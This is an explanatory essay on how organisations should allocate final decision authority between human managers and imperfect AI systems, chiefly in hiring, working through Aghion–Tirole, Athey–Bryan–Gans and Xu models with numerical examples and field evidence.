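# Human decision rights over AI-assisted decisions when the AI is imperfect

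## What it means for a person to keep the final decision

A decision right is the formal right to make the choice that takes effect. Firms, hospitals and governments have always had to settle who holds such rights, for example whether a surgeon or a committee does. Organisations now use AI systems to score job applicants, pick files for audit, flag suspected fraud and advise judges on sentences, so someone must also settle whether a person or the AI has the last word when they disagree. An organisation could let the AI decide if it never erred, but real systems make mistakes, and the people who might catch them have their own aims and limited patience for checking.

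Suppose a firm has one post to fill and four hundred applications. It has bought an AI that reads and scores every application. A hiring manager can also read applications, phone former employers and interview people, all of which takes hours. The firm's owner wants whoever will do the job best. The owner is the *principal*, the party on whose behalf somebody makes the decision. In other settings, the principal might be a hospital or the public. The manager is the *human decision maker*. Economists call this person the agent, which is confusing now that the word also means an AI system that acts by itself.

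Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use a hiring manager as an example. The manager may want to discriminate by race or gender, against the owner's wishes, but may also notice things about an applicant that no CV contains. Taking the decision away from the manager prevents the discrimination, but it also means some of this knowledge goes unused.

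Screening of this kind is common. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million real applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten, more than chance would produce. Applicants had to apply widely to be sure that a human would consider them.

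### Four arrangements

The firm can arrange the decision in four basic ways.

| Arrangement | Whose choice takes effect | In the hiring firm |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The person's | The manager reads the applications without any scores |
| Human authority | The person's, after hearing the AI | The manager sees the scores and may still hire someone with a low one |
| AI authority | The AI's, after hearing the person | The manager reports on the interviews, and the AI's ranking settles who gets the job |
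| Divided cases | The AI's in some cases, the person's in the rest | The AI rejects obvious mismatches, and the manager decides about everyone else |

Under human authority, a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation is an *override*. Under AI authority, the manager is still useful because the AI will sometimes fail to identify a best applicant, and the firm then uses the manager's suggestion.

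Leaving the final decision to people can work well. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) describes a field experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated all the interviews and made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer, and those hired were no less productive. The AI gave the recruiters better information, which they were free to use or ignore.

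The boundaries between the arrangements are less sharp than a table makes them look. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, describes a trend in research towards treating decision authority as a continuum. A firm can also assign each decision in a hiring process separately, including what the job description says, who is shortlisted and who gets the offer. A manager may hold the decision right over the offer and have had no part in the earlier decisions.

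### Formal and real authority

Having the right to decide is different from having effective control over decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the first *formal authority* and the second *real authority*, and explains how a person can have one without the other.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects, which all look alike until somebody investigates. One project is best for the superior, and another may be best for the subordinate. At least one is so bad that neither would want to pick blindly. Each puts personal effort into investigating and learns either everything about the projects or nothing. If the superior learns the facts, she picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes. If she learns nothing, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because his favourite is still worth something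 to her and a blind choice could be a disaster. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

A hiring manager with four hundred unread applications and a list of scores acts sensibly by inviting the people at the top of the list, but the decision then rests on the scores rather than the manager's own judgment. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority from a superior to subordinates in this way, including when the superior has too many subordinates to supervise and when a decision is urgent. Both conditions are common in recruitment.

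The prediction holds up well in the laboratory. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) had 504 people, mostly students, play versions of this game for money. Players who held the decision right but had learned nothing followed the other player's recommendation about 95 percent of the time, while those who had learned the facts nearly always chose their own favourite.

Recruiters can find it hard to see the gap between the two sorts of authority in their own work. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States in late 2025 who had used generative AI in hiring. Most felt that they alone were in control. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" said one. Yet they used AI to work out what a job required, write interview questions and scoring rubrics, and summarise candidates' answers, and they seldom checked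 the results. One recruiter moved applicants approved by a bot on to interview "almost blindly" but still felt in control because the responsibility was theirs. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it shows that an AI can gain real authority well before the moment of choice by shaping what the manager will later look at. According to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator concluded that most employers thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions that the tools were in practice making.

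People may follow an AI even when the evidence is in front of them. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 participants sets of five résumés and asked them to pick three people to interview. Without AI advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI's recommendations favoured one social group over another, participants favoured the same group up to 90 percent of the time. But the researchers had matched the main candidates for quality, so participants lost little by following the AI in any one choice, and the study doesn't show how many would have followed it towards a plainly worse applicant.

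*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) gives a test for whether a manager has real as well as formal authority. The test was written for research laboratories but applies equally well here. Approval has substance only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections to it, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. The manager must also have done some of that inspecting, which takes effort.

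### Why the right to decide makes people work

Real authority belongs to whoever has the information. Aghion and Tirole's main finding is that information depends in turn on who holds the formal right to decide. A subordinate gains little from investigating if his superior has investigated too, because she will pick her own favourite option regardless. The more closely she investigates, the more of his work is wasted and the less of it he does. If he has the right to decide, nobody can overrule him, so he can act on whatever he finds and puts more effort into finding it. The superior loses some control, since he now picks his own favourite, which may not be hers.

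In hiring, the AI corresponds to the superior and the hiring manager to the subordinate. Two days of interviewing can change who gets the job if the manager has authority, but if the AI has it, its ranking may decide the hire regardless. The manager then naturally interviews less.

Aghion and Tirole note an exception in a footnote. The right to decide can lead a subordinate to investigate less if he already knows of an option that benefits him and harms his superior, because he can simply choose that option. For example, a manager with the right to hire could choose his unqualified nephew without looking at other candidates. The superior can restore the usual result by ruling out the option beforehand or keeping a veto over it.

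A principal can also delegate only partially. In what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the subordinate acts without asking, and the superior may reverse the act later at a considerable loss. The firm might let the manager hire freely but keep the power to withdraw an offer. Since withdrawing an offer is expensive and embarrassing, the firm would do it only when the choice was very bad, so the manager would keep most of the motivation that comes with deciding.

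Fehr and colleagues found the predicted effect on effort, but it was more extreme than the theory implied. Players with the decision right put in more effort than predicted, and between 30 and 50 percent of those without it put in none, even though a little effort cost almost nothing and would have earned them money. If managers react to an AI as these players reacted to each other, taking away their final say could reduce their attention more than a calculation based on self-interest would suggest. But every player in the experiment faced another person, and losing the final say to a machine may feel different.

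The same experiment gives a reason to treat a manager's wish to keep the final say as only weak evidence that the firm gains by it. In the two versions where players would have earned more by handing over the decision right, they did so only 36 and 43 percent of the time, and those who did earned 30 and 45 percent more than those who did not. Fehr and colleagues trace much of this reluctance to a dislike of being overruled.

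### What changes when one party is an AI

Theories of decision rights largely predate modern AI, as *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out, and they do not consider an AI model as a possible decision-maker. Athey and colleagues adapted the old theory by replacing the superior's own investigation with an AI's, which changes the problem in several ways.

An AI needs no incentive to work hard. Once the firm has paid for it, scoring another application costs almost nothing, and the AI works just as thoroughly when a person has the final decision. The firm therefore only has to worry about the manager's motivation. The drawback is that an AI always has time to check people's work. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a superior who is too busy to check on her subordinates leaves them alone, and they work harder as a result, so a firm can even profit from keeping its superiors overloaded.

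A firm can also, in principle, build an AI to serve the principal. Unlike a manager, the AI has no relatives to favour or career to advance. However, somebody has to specify what the principal wants in a form a computer can use, and the data may reflect other people's wishes. If managers have tended to hire people who look like themselves, an AI that learns from their past choices will probably do the same, as Miller (2020) explains in an account of Athey's work for Stanford's business school. But most firms buy their AI from someone else. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) compared versions of a publicly available language model from before and after the training that developers use to instil values such as honesty and harm avoidance. The training changed how the model prioritised a firm's stakeholders. A firm that buys a model gets those priorities with it and cannot easily change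 them.

Finally, an AI misses whatever nobody has recorded as data. One recruiter interviewed by Surati and colleagues claimed to know each team's "microculture", and so who would fit in, and added that "AI doesn't know that". Such knowledge may be real, and it is the best reason to keep a person involved. But it is hard to tell apart from prejudice, because judgements of "fit" are a well-known way for bias to enter hiring. Fewer facts also go unrecorded now that AI interviews turn conversations into data. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which candidates shortlisted using AI interviews passed the final interview at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than those shortlisted from résumés.

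### What the answer depends on

Whether the owner should let the manager keep the last word comes down to three quantities.

The AI's *reliability* is the probability that it identifies the best option for the principal. This is a stricter standard than predicting well. An AI that perfectly predicts which applicants past managers would have liked is unreliable if the owner wants something else.

*Human alignment* measures how well the principal, such as a firm's owner, does when the person deciding gets the option they prefer. If the best applicant would be worth 100 to the firm and the manager's favourite would be worth 80, the manager's alignment is 80 percent. ("AI alignment" usually refers to an AI's aims, but here alignment refers to the manager's.) The owner loses little by leaving the decision to a manager with 95 percent alignment, but at 30 percent, even a manager who reads every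 page of the applications may choose worse for the owner than a mediocre AI would.

The third is how strongly the person's effort responds to holding the decision right and to the quality of the AI. Effort means the demanding work of learning about the options, and we can measure it by the chance that this work succeeds. Some managers will read applications carefully whatever the software does, but others will stop once the scores look good enough, leaving nobody to check the cases where the AI fails. Athey argues that an owner may do better to leave managers of the second kind in charge, even when the AI would make the better decision, because being in charge keeps them paying attention.

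## A model of whether the person or the AI should decide

An owner who lets a manager make a decision gets more of the manager's attention, but gets a worse outcome whenever the manager's preferred option differs from the owner's. Athey and colleagues' model, adapted from Aghion and Tirole's, quantifies both effects. Economists still draw on the result. For example, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) restates it to support the view that checking AI's work becomes the valuable activity once AI has made the work cheap.

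### The options and the order of events

The manager starts with a set of options that all look alike, such as a pile of unread applications. One is the owner's favourite, and choosing it gives the owner a payoff of B and the manager a payoff of βb. Another is the manager's favourite, which gives the manager b and the owner αB. Both α (alpha) and β (beta) are above 0 and at most 1.

Alpha is the human alignment defined in the previous section. Beta measures the reverse, the share of the manager's best possible payoff that the manager gets when the firm hires the owner's favourite. The two can differ a lot. For example, a manager who will share an office with the new colleague may care strongly which of two good applicants gets the job, while the choice makes little difference to the owner.

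As in Aghion and Tirole's model, choosing blindly is too risky for either side. There is also a safe option worth zero to both, which in the hiring case is leaving the post empty. Since α and β are above zero, each side prefers the other's favourite to an empty post.

The owner first gives the decision right to either the manager or the AI. The manager then chooses an effort level e, which is the probability of learning what every option is worth, and bears a cost g(e). Next, whichever of the two lacks the decision right reports what it has found. The report can leave things out but cannot contain falsehoods, because the other side can check it. Finally, the holder of the decision right chooses an option.

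The first bit of effort costs the manager almost nothing, each further bit costs more than the last, and complete certainty would have an infinite cost. The AI learns the value of every option with probability E, its reliability, at no cost beyond the purchase price. If it succeeds, it recommends the owner's favourite option, and otherwise it recommends nothing.

### What each side can expect

Four things can happen, depending on who has learned the facts.

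| Who learns the facts | Probability | Outcome if the manager decides | Outcome if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | eE | Manager's favourite | Owner's favourite |
| Only the manager | e(1 − E) | Manager's favourite | Manager's favourite |
| Only the AI | (1 − e)E | Owner's favourite | Owner's favourite |
| Neither | (1 − e)(1 − E) | Post stays empty | Post stays empty |

In the last column of the second row, the manager has real authority because he reports only on the applicant he likes best, and the owner would rather hire that applicant than nobody. In the third row, the AI has real authority.

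Adding up the rows gives the owner's expected payoff under each arrangement:

Human authority: eαB + (1 − e)EB

AI authority: EB + (1 − E)eαB

The manager's expected payoffs have the same shape, with the cost of effort taken off:

Human authority: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

AI authority: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

The two arrangements lead to different choices only in the first row of the table, where both the manager and the AI have learned the facts. There the AI's choice is worth B to the owner and the manager's only αB. So if the manager worked equally hard under both arrangements, AI authority would be better for the owner by eE(1 − α)B. In the model, human authority can be better for the owner only if it makes the manager work harder. The manager's superior knowledge of people is not a reason to give him the final decision, because the owner can use that knowledge under AI authority too.

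### Why the manager works harder when he decides

Consider first a manager who holds the decision right. If his investigation succeeds, he picks his favourite and gets b. If it fails, he falls back on the AI, which has a recommendation with probability E, and that recommendation is worth βb to him. Success therefore improves his position by b − Eβb. He keeps adding effort until the cost of the next bit, written g′(e), equals that gain:

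g′(e) = (1 − Eβ)b

Under AI authority, the manager's success changes nothing when the AI has succeeded too. It counts only when the AI has failed, which happens with probability 1 − E, and then it brings him b where he would otherwise have had nothing:

g′(e) = (1 − E)b

Because β is at most 1, the first gain is at least as large as the second, and the manager puts in at least as much effort when he decides as when the AI does. The difference between the two gains is E(1 − β)b. It is zero if β = 1, because a manager who likes the AI's choice as much as his own doesn't care which of them decides. It is also zero if E = 0, because there is then effectively no AI and the two arrangements are the same.

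Athey and colleagues call the drop in effort under AI authority the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". A manager who decides may also put in a little less effort, because the AI is there as a backstop. E has a minus sign in both conditions, so effort falls as the AI improves under either arrangement. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people do put in less effort when an AI's predictions look confident.

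### When the extra effort is worth its price

Write eₕ for the manager's effort under human authority and eₐ for his effort under AI authority. Subtracting one of the owner's payoffs from the other, and measuring in units of B, gives the owner's gain from human authority:

(eₕ − eₐ)(α − E) − eₐE(1 − α)

The first part is the value of the extra effort. When a deciding manager learns the facts, the owner gets α. If he learns nothing, the owner gets whatever the AI comes up with, which is worth E on average. Each additional success is therefore worth α − E. The second part is the loss in cases where the manager would have learned the facts anyway and the AI has learned them too. In those cases, the owner gets α instead of the 1 that AI authority would have brought.

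This explains why the AI should decide once E is at least α. Suppose the AI finds the best applicant 80 percent of the time and the manager's favourite is worth 75 percent of the best. Every time the manager's research succeeds, he replaces an AI recommendation worth 80 percent of the best on average with a choice worth 75 percent. His diligence then costs the owner money, and giving him a reason to be more diligent increases the loss. Aghion and Tirole made the same point about human superiors. A superior who knows enough but has delegated anyway would prefer her subordinate to stay ignorant, so she might as well keep the right to decide.

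When E is below α, the answer depends on how strongly the manager reacts. Rearranging the expression above, human authority is better for the owner if

eₕ / eₐ > α(1 − E) / (α − E)

This condition holds for any effort cost, and an owner could in principle estimate both sides of it. The table gives the percentage by which holding the decision right must raise the manager's effort for human authority to be worthwhile.

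| Human alignment | E = 0.25 | E = 0.5 | E = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9 | 4% | 13% | 50% |
| α = 0.75 | 13% | 50% | Never enough |
| α = 0.65 | 22% | 117% | Never enough |

A well-aligned manager working beside a mediocre AI needs to put in only slightly more effort when he has the decision right to justify having it. A manager with an alignment of 0.65 would have to more than double his effort. Some people do increase their effort that much. In one version of Fehr and colleagues' game, where the two players' interests conflicted strongly, theory predicted that players would choose a 55 percent chance of learning the facts if they held the decision right and a 25 percent chance if they did not. They actually chose about 65 and 15 percent.

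### A worked example

To get exact cut-offs, the model needs a particular cost of effort. A simple one is e²/2, for which the cost of the next bit of effort is just e. Set B = 1, and keep b at or below 1 so that effort stays a probability. The manager's effort is then (1 − Eβ)b under human authority and (1 − E)b under AI authority. Putting these into the condition for human authority makes b drop out:

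(1 − Eβ)(α − E) > α(1 − E)²

Multiplying out, cancelling α on both sides and dividing by E leaves

2α − 1 − αβ > (α − β)E

The condition can hold only if α exceeds 1/(2 − β). Even then it holds only while

E < (2α − 1 − αβ) / (α − β)

If β = 0.5, the manager gets half of his best payoff when the firm hires the owner's favourite, and human authority requires an alignment above two thirds. At α = 0.9, the manager should decide until the AI's reliability reaches 0.875. At α = 0.75, the cut-off is 0.5, and at α = 0.65 the AI should decide however unreliable it is. An owner who thinks a manager is "about 70 percent aligned" still knows little about where the cut-off lies, because it rises steeply from zero at α = 0.67 to 0.5 at α = 0.75.

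The minimum alignment also depends on β. It is close to one half if the manager gets almost nothing from the AI's choice, and rises towards 1 as he comes to like the AI's choice as much as his own. If α and β are equal, human authority is never the better choice with this cost of effort. For it to be better, the manager has to care more about the difference between the two favourites than the owner does, relative to what each has at stake. In Aghion and Tirole's original model, a superior has a further reason to delegate, because doing so saves some of her own effort, but there is no such saving when the AI costs nothing to run.

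In an example with one firm, α = 0.9, β = 0.5, b = 0.6 and E = 0.5, so the AI identifies the best applicant half the time.

If the manager decides, success is worth (1 − 0.25) × 0.6 = 0.45 to him, and he chooses an effort of 0.45. The owner gets 0.45 × 0.9 from the manager's successes and 0.55 × 0.5 from the AI's recommendations in the remaining cases, for a total of 0.68. If the AI decides, the manager's effort falls to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The owner gets 0.5 from the AI and 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 from the manager when the AI fails, for a total of 0.635.

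| Arrangement | Manager's effort | Owner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI with no manager | None | 0.50 |
| Manager with no AI | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| AI authority, manager advising | 0.30 | 0.635 |
| Human authority, AI advising | 0.45 | 0.68 |

Having the last word raises the manager's effort by 0.15. Each unit of effort is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 to the owner, so the owner gains 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06. But the owner loses 0.1 in each case where both the manager and the AI know the answer. At the lower effort level, these make up 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 of all cases, so the loss is 0.015. The owner is therefore better off by 0.045 when the manager has authority.

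Most of the benefit in this firm comes from having both the manager and the AI. Who has final authority matters less. With these values of α, β and b, human authority is ahead by at most about 0.046, whatever the AI's reliability. The difference is tiny near the cut-off, so an owner who misjudges E slightly there loses almost nothing.

If only the manager's alignment, α, changes, to 0.65, the ranking reverses. Human authority now yields 0.5675 and AI authority 0.5975. The manager works exactly as hard as before because α doesn't enter his own calculation. He also wants the right to decide just as much. After subtracting the cost of his effort, he expects about 0.25 with that right and 0.195 without it, whether or not his favourites suit the owner. How much he wants the right therefore doesn't indicate whether he should have it.

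The cut-offs depend on how readily effort responds to reward. Athey and colleagues also consider a more general cost, e raised to the power 1 + γ and divided by 1 + γ. The example above is the case where γ (gamma) is 1, and a larger γ makes effort less responsive. The ratio of the two effort levels becomes

eₕ / eₐ = [(1 − Eβ) / (1 − E)] to the power 1/γ

With α = 0.9 and E = 0.5, giving the manager the decision right is worthwhile only if it raises effort by at least 12.5 percent. If γ is 4, it raises effort by only 11 percent, so the AI should decide even though the manager is well aligned. With α = 0.65, the right must raise effort by 117 percent. If γ is 0.5, it raises effort by 125 percent, so the manager should decide. The conclusion that a manager with an alignment of 0.65 should never have the decision right therefore depends on the assumed cost of effort, and it would not apply to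 a manager who reacted as strongly as the players in the laboratory.

The January 2020 working paper inverts this effort ratio, which would make AI authority always the better choice, and describes a derivative as the benefit of AI authority. But its payoffs are correct, and the cut-offs above follow from them. Athey and colleagues published a version in *AEA Papers and Proceedings* later that year, and its abstract states the same conclusions as the working paper's abstract.

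### Four types of AI

The model also implies that the most accurate AI available is not always the most profitable for the owner, because a better AI makes the manager work less. Athey and colleagues combine the choice of AI with the choice of who decides, and identify four types of AI.

| | The owner wants the best AI available | The owner may gain from a worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
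| The person decides | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

Replacement AI is nearly always right and close to free of bias, so it holds the decision right, and further training aims to make the manager unnecessary. Most people have this case in mind when they talk about automation. The data a firm already has may not be good enough for such training, so the firm may need to run repeated experiments. A hiring firm, for example, would have to take on some people its usual process rejects and see how they do. Miller points out that such data can be prohibitively expensive.

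In the case called Unreliable AI, the owner makes the AI unreliable on purpose. The manager is poorly aligned and the AI is potentially strong, so the AI decides. But the firm still needs someone to find an applicant when the AI finds none, and this manager works much less as the AI improves. The owner therefore does best with an AI that fails often enough to keep the manager working.

With antagonistic AI, the manager is well aligned with the owner and makes the final decision, but his effort falls steeply as the AI improves. The owner can respond by choosing an AI whose recommendations the manager particularly dislikes, so that he does his own research to avoid having to accept them.

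With augmentation AI, the person decides, the AI advises, and every improvement in the AI benefits the owner. Most firms would say they have this type. Miller's example is systems that review and rank loan or job applications without making the lending or hiring decision. The AI interviewer in Jabarian and Henkel's field experiment also fits this description.

Athey and colleagues attach three conditions to it. The AI must be fairly weak at present, the person must be well aligned, and the person's effort must respond only weakly to improvements in the AI. The first two fit the cut-offs. With β = 0.5 and the simple cost of effort, a manager with an alignment of 0.9 keeps the decision until the AI is right seven times out of eight, while one with an alignment of 0.75 loses it once the AI is right half the time.

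The third condition requires that the manager's effort not respond much to the AI, even though he holds the decision right because his effort responds to that right. Both can be true when β is low. Having the last word adds E(1 − β)b to what the manager gains from finding the facts, while a rise of one percentage point in the AI's reliability takes away only one hundredth of βb. With a low β, the manager stands to lose a lot whenever the AI's choice takes effect, so the decision right motivates him strongly, but a somewhat better AI gives him little reason to reduce his effort.

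The firm in the worked example has an augmentation AI. Raising E from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the manager's effort from 0.45 to 0.42 but still raises the owner's payoff from 0.68 to about 0.73. With other values, a better AI can leave the owner worse off.

Whether a product counts as augmentation AI therefore depends on who uses it. The same ranking software could be augmentation AI in a branch with a well-aligned manager, but should hold the decision right in a branch where the manager favours friends. A product can also stop being augmentation AI as it improves. Unless the manager's aims match the owner's perfectly, a steadily improving AI eventually crosses the cut-off beyond which the owner does better by giving it the decision right. A firm that adopted human authority because its AI was weak has a reason to reconsider whenever it buys a new version.

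Miller also notes that human biases influence decisions more under augmentation than when the AI decides, a drawback that diagrams of "human in the loop" systems tend to leave out. In the worked example, the owner accepts a payoff of 0.9 instead of 1 every time the manager knows which applicant he prefers, even when the AI has found the better one. If the lost 0.1 reflects a slightly worse fit for the job, it may be worth accepting in return for the manager's attention. If it reflects discrimination, the owner's loss is a poor measure of the harm, because the payoffs leave out the rejected applicant's interests.

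### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that everyone knows E. In practice, the owner and the manager both have to estimate it, and the manager's effort depends on how reliable he believes the AI is. If the AI in the example succeeds half the time but the manager believes it succeeds nine times in ten, his effort drops from 0.45 to 0.33 and the owner's payoff drops from 0.68 to about 0.63, even though the manager holds the decision right. The model also assumes that the AI pursues the owner's interests, which an owner who did not build the AI may be unable to confirm.

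A less obvious assumption is that the AI's failures are visible. In the basic model, the AI either identifies the owner's favourite or makes no recommendation, so everybody can see when they need the manager. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, modern AI tools tend to fail rarely and unpredictably. Software that ranks applicants produces a ranking whether or not it is right.

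Hidden failures strengthen the case for letting the manager decide. Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time and otherwise confidently recommends someone who costs the firm as much as the best applicant would have brought in. Following it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, while a manager with an alignment of 0.85 who has done his research brings in 0.85. The rule that the AI should decide when E is at least α would still give the AI the last word, since 0.9 is more than 0.85. But an AI that does not detect its mistake will not defer to the manager, so the owner is better off if an informed manager can override it. The size of the advantage depends on how bad the hidden mistakes are, which E does not measure.

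The formulas also multiply the manager's chance of success by the AI's, which treats the two as independent. If the same applications are hard for both to judge, the manager will seldom be able to help when the AI fails. But if he is good at judging the applications that the AI handles badly, he is worth more than the model implies under either arrangement.

An owner could offer a manager money to work harder, but the basic model rules this out. Aghion and Tirole give two justifications. The manager may dislike uncertain income so much that bonuses do not work, or the benefit to the owner may be something a contract cannot specify. The second is plausible in hiring, where a new colleague's quality may take years to emerge and then be hard to prove.

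The assumption matters because, as Aghion and Tirole show, a large enough bonus for the owner's best outcome makes the subordinate recommend the owner's favourite every time. The manager and the AI would then choose the same applicant, so it would not matter which of them decided. Decision rights are therefore a tool for owners who cannot pay for attention and good judgement directly.

Motivating people to oversee an AI may cost firms more as the AI becomes more reliable, which Bastani and Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) explains why, using a model in which a person checks an AI's output that is wrong with probability p. More effort makes the person more likely to catch an error, but it affects the result only when the AI has made a mistake. If the firm pays a fixed bonus for each correct result, the expected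 reward for additional effort therefore shrinks in proportion to p as the AI improves.

Suppose that effort e catches an error with probability e and costs e²/2. The checker chooses an effort of p times the bonus, where p is the probability that the AI errs. To get an effort of one half, the firm must offer a bonus of 5 if the AI errs one time in ten, and 50 if it errs one time in a hundred. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment that depends only on observed accuracy, and rises with it, has to grow without limit as p approaches zero, and that random spot checks do not help.

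Their remedy is for the firm to plant errors, making the AI give a wrong answer in a small share of tasks for which the firm already knows the right one, and to pay a bonus to anyone who catches them. Effort then depends on the share of planted errors and the size of the bonus, and no longer on the AI's own accuracy. With the same cost of effort, planting errors in 5 percent of tasks and paying 10 for each one caught also produces an effort of one half, at an expected cost of 0.25 per task. The checkers must be unable to tell planted errors from ordinary ones. The firm can easily know the right answers when the task is labelling images, but usually not when it is choosing among four hundred applicants, so in hiring the decision right may remain the more practical way to keep people attentive.

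*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2020) provides field evidence that authority can work where pay does not. The experiment compared the two among 600 government officers who buy supplies in Punjab, Pakistan. Giving officers more autonomy from the people who monitored them increased the time they spent on procurement. Autonomy alone cut the prices they paid by 9 percent without reducing quality, while performance pay had little effect except where the monitor approved purchases promptly.

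This only partly supports the model's claim that the right to decide makes people work. The extra time led to lower prices only where monitors had been causing delays, so some of the benefit came from removing delays that an AI would not cause. An AI that approves or rejects a purchase instantly is more like the prompt monitors, under whom pay lowered prices but additional autonomy did not.

Finally, the model assumes that the manager stays in the job whoever has the last word. Aghion and Tirole also consider what happens if he might leave. A decision right is worth something to the person who holds it, so an employer who takes it away may have to pay a higher wage or give up control over something else. If effort is fixed, the right should go to whichever side loses more when the other's favourite is chosen. The owner loses (1 − α)B and the manager loses (1 − β)b, which are 0.1 and 0.3 in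 the worked example. If both amounts are in money, the manager would accept a pay cut large enough to compensate the owner for letting him decide, even if having the last word didn't make him work harder.

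## How far the person's aims match the principal's

In the model, a single number, α, describes the manager's aims, and the owner knows its value. A real owner sees only that the manager usually follows the AI and sometimes overrides it. The manager may override the AI because he knows something it doesn't, or because he wants something the owner doesn't. The owner would like to allow the first kind of override and prevent the second, but can't tell them apart at the time.

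### What misalignment looks like in practice

Favouritism is the most familiar way a person's aims differ from the principal's. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) cites a case study of elite professional services firms in which shared leisure activities were among the strongest influences on who got hired.

Trying to avoid blame can do as much damage. Someone whose boss punishes one kind of mistake more than another will avoid that kind, even when the other costs the firm more. The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle* reports that grocery store managers often override accurate AI recommendations about how much to order. They order too much because their performance targets penalise empty shelves much more than food that spoils in the back room.

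Fear of blame can also lead people to follow the AI's advice. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability for mistakes.

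Some people want to avoid extra work. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) gives the example of child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of possible maltreatment. Reports with very high scores go forward automatically, and a social worker decides about the rest. Investigations are extra work for the social worker, who might therefore start too few of them, despite knowing things about the families that the score leaves out.

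Others give in to pressure from people they deal with. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who decide which products to stock in company-owned and independently owned shops. The independent owners were careful with cash and saw the predictive model as a sales ploy. Managers overrode the model about equally often for both kinds of shop. But only 7 percent of overrides for company shops meant stocking less than the model recommended, compared with 37 percent for independent shops, and these overrides made stocking decisions worse.

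### When private knowledge justifies leaving the decision to a person

In Athey and colleagues' model, the manager can prove what he has found, so the owner can use his findings even if the AI decides. But managers learn much that they can't prove. An impression from an interview, for example, may be accurate but impossible to write down in a form that anyone else could check. In Xu's model, the principal can use this kind of knowledge only by letting the person decide. The model leaves out effort, so it gives a separate reason for human authority that doesn't depend on motivating the person to work.

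For example, an owner and a manager are considering one job applicant, who will turn out to be either good or bad. The AI's prediction gives them both the same probability that the applicant is good. The owner can act on the prediction or leave the choice to the manager, who also has private information. Each has a cut-off probability, above which they want to hire and below which they want to reject.

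Suppose a good hire is worth 3 to the owner, a bad one is worth −2, and rejecting the applicant is worth 0. If the applicant would be a good hire with probability p, the owner expects 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 from hiring, which is positive when p is above 0.4. The manager gets the blame for bad hires, so for him a good hire is worth 2 and a bad one −3, and his cut-off is 0.6. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the owner wants to hire and the manager does not. Xu calls this range the *disagreement interval*.

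Now suppose the AI estimates the probability at 0.5. If the owner acts on that estimate, they hire the applicant and expect a payoff of 0.5. Their expected payoff from leaving the decision to the manager depends on how the manager's information could change the probability.

| The manager's information moves the probability to | What the manager does | Owner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.8, equally often | Rejects at 0.2, hires at 0.8 | 1.0 |
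| 0.45 four times in five, otherwise 0.7 | Rejects at 0.45, hires at 0.7 | 0.3 |

With the information in the top row, the manager does what the owner would have done with the same facts, and the owner's payoff doubles. With the information in the bottom row, the owner would have hired the applicant whatever the manager learned, since 0.45 and 0.7 are both above 0.4. The only effect of letting the manager decide is then that he turns away people the owner wants.

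Xu proves that this holds generally. Leaving the decision to the person is worthwhile only if their information could move the probability below both cut-offs and could also move it above both. A large movement is not enough. For example, 0.45 and 0.7 are 0.25 apart, which is more than the width of the disagreement interval, but 0.45 falls inside that interval. The condition also fails when the AI is already so confident that nothing the manager might learn could change the right choice.

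Better information can lead a person to make worse decisions for the owner. Suppose the AI predicts a probability of 0.7, at which the manager and the owner both want to hire, and the owner's expected payoff is 1.5. If the manager's information moves the probability only to 0.65 or 0.75, he hires either way and the owner's expected payoff stays at 1.5. If better information moves it to 0.5 or 0.9, he rejects the applicant at 0.5, whom the owner would have hired, and the expected payoff falls to 1.25. If still better information moves it to 0.1 or 0.9, the expected payoff rises to 1.875, because the manager then rejects only applicants the owner would also reject.

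Having a better-informed manager can leave an owner worse off if the owner must leave every decision to a person, but never if the owner can take the decision back. Xu shows that there are always some cases in which requiring a human in the loop leads to worse decisions than acting on the prediction alone, unless the person's aims match the principal's perfectly or the person might learn something that would settle the matter for certain. Xu reads the human oversight requirement in the EU's AI Act as a rule of this kind, although overseeing a system need not mean making each decision.

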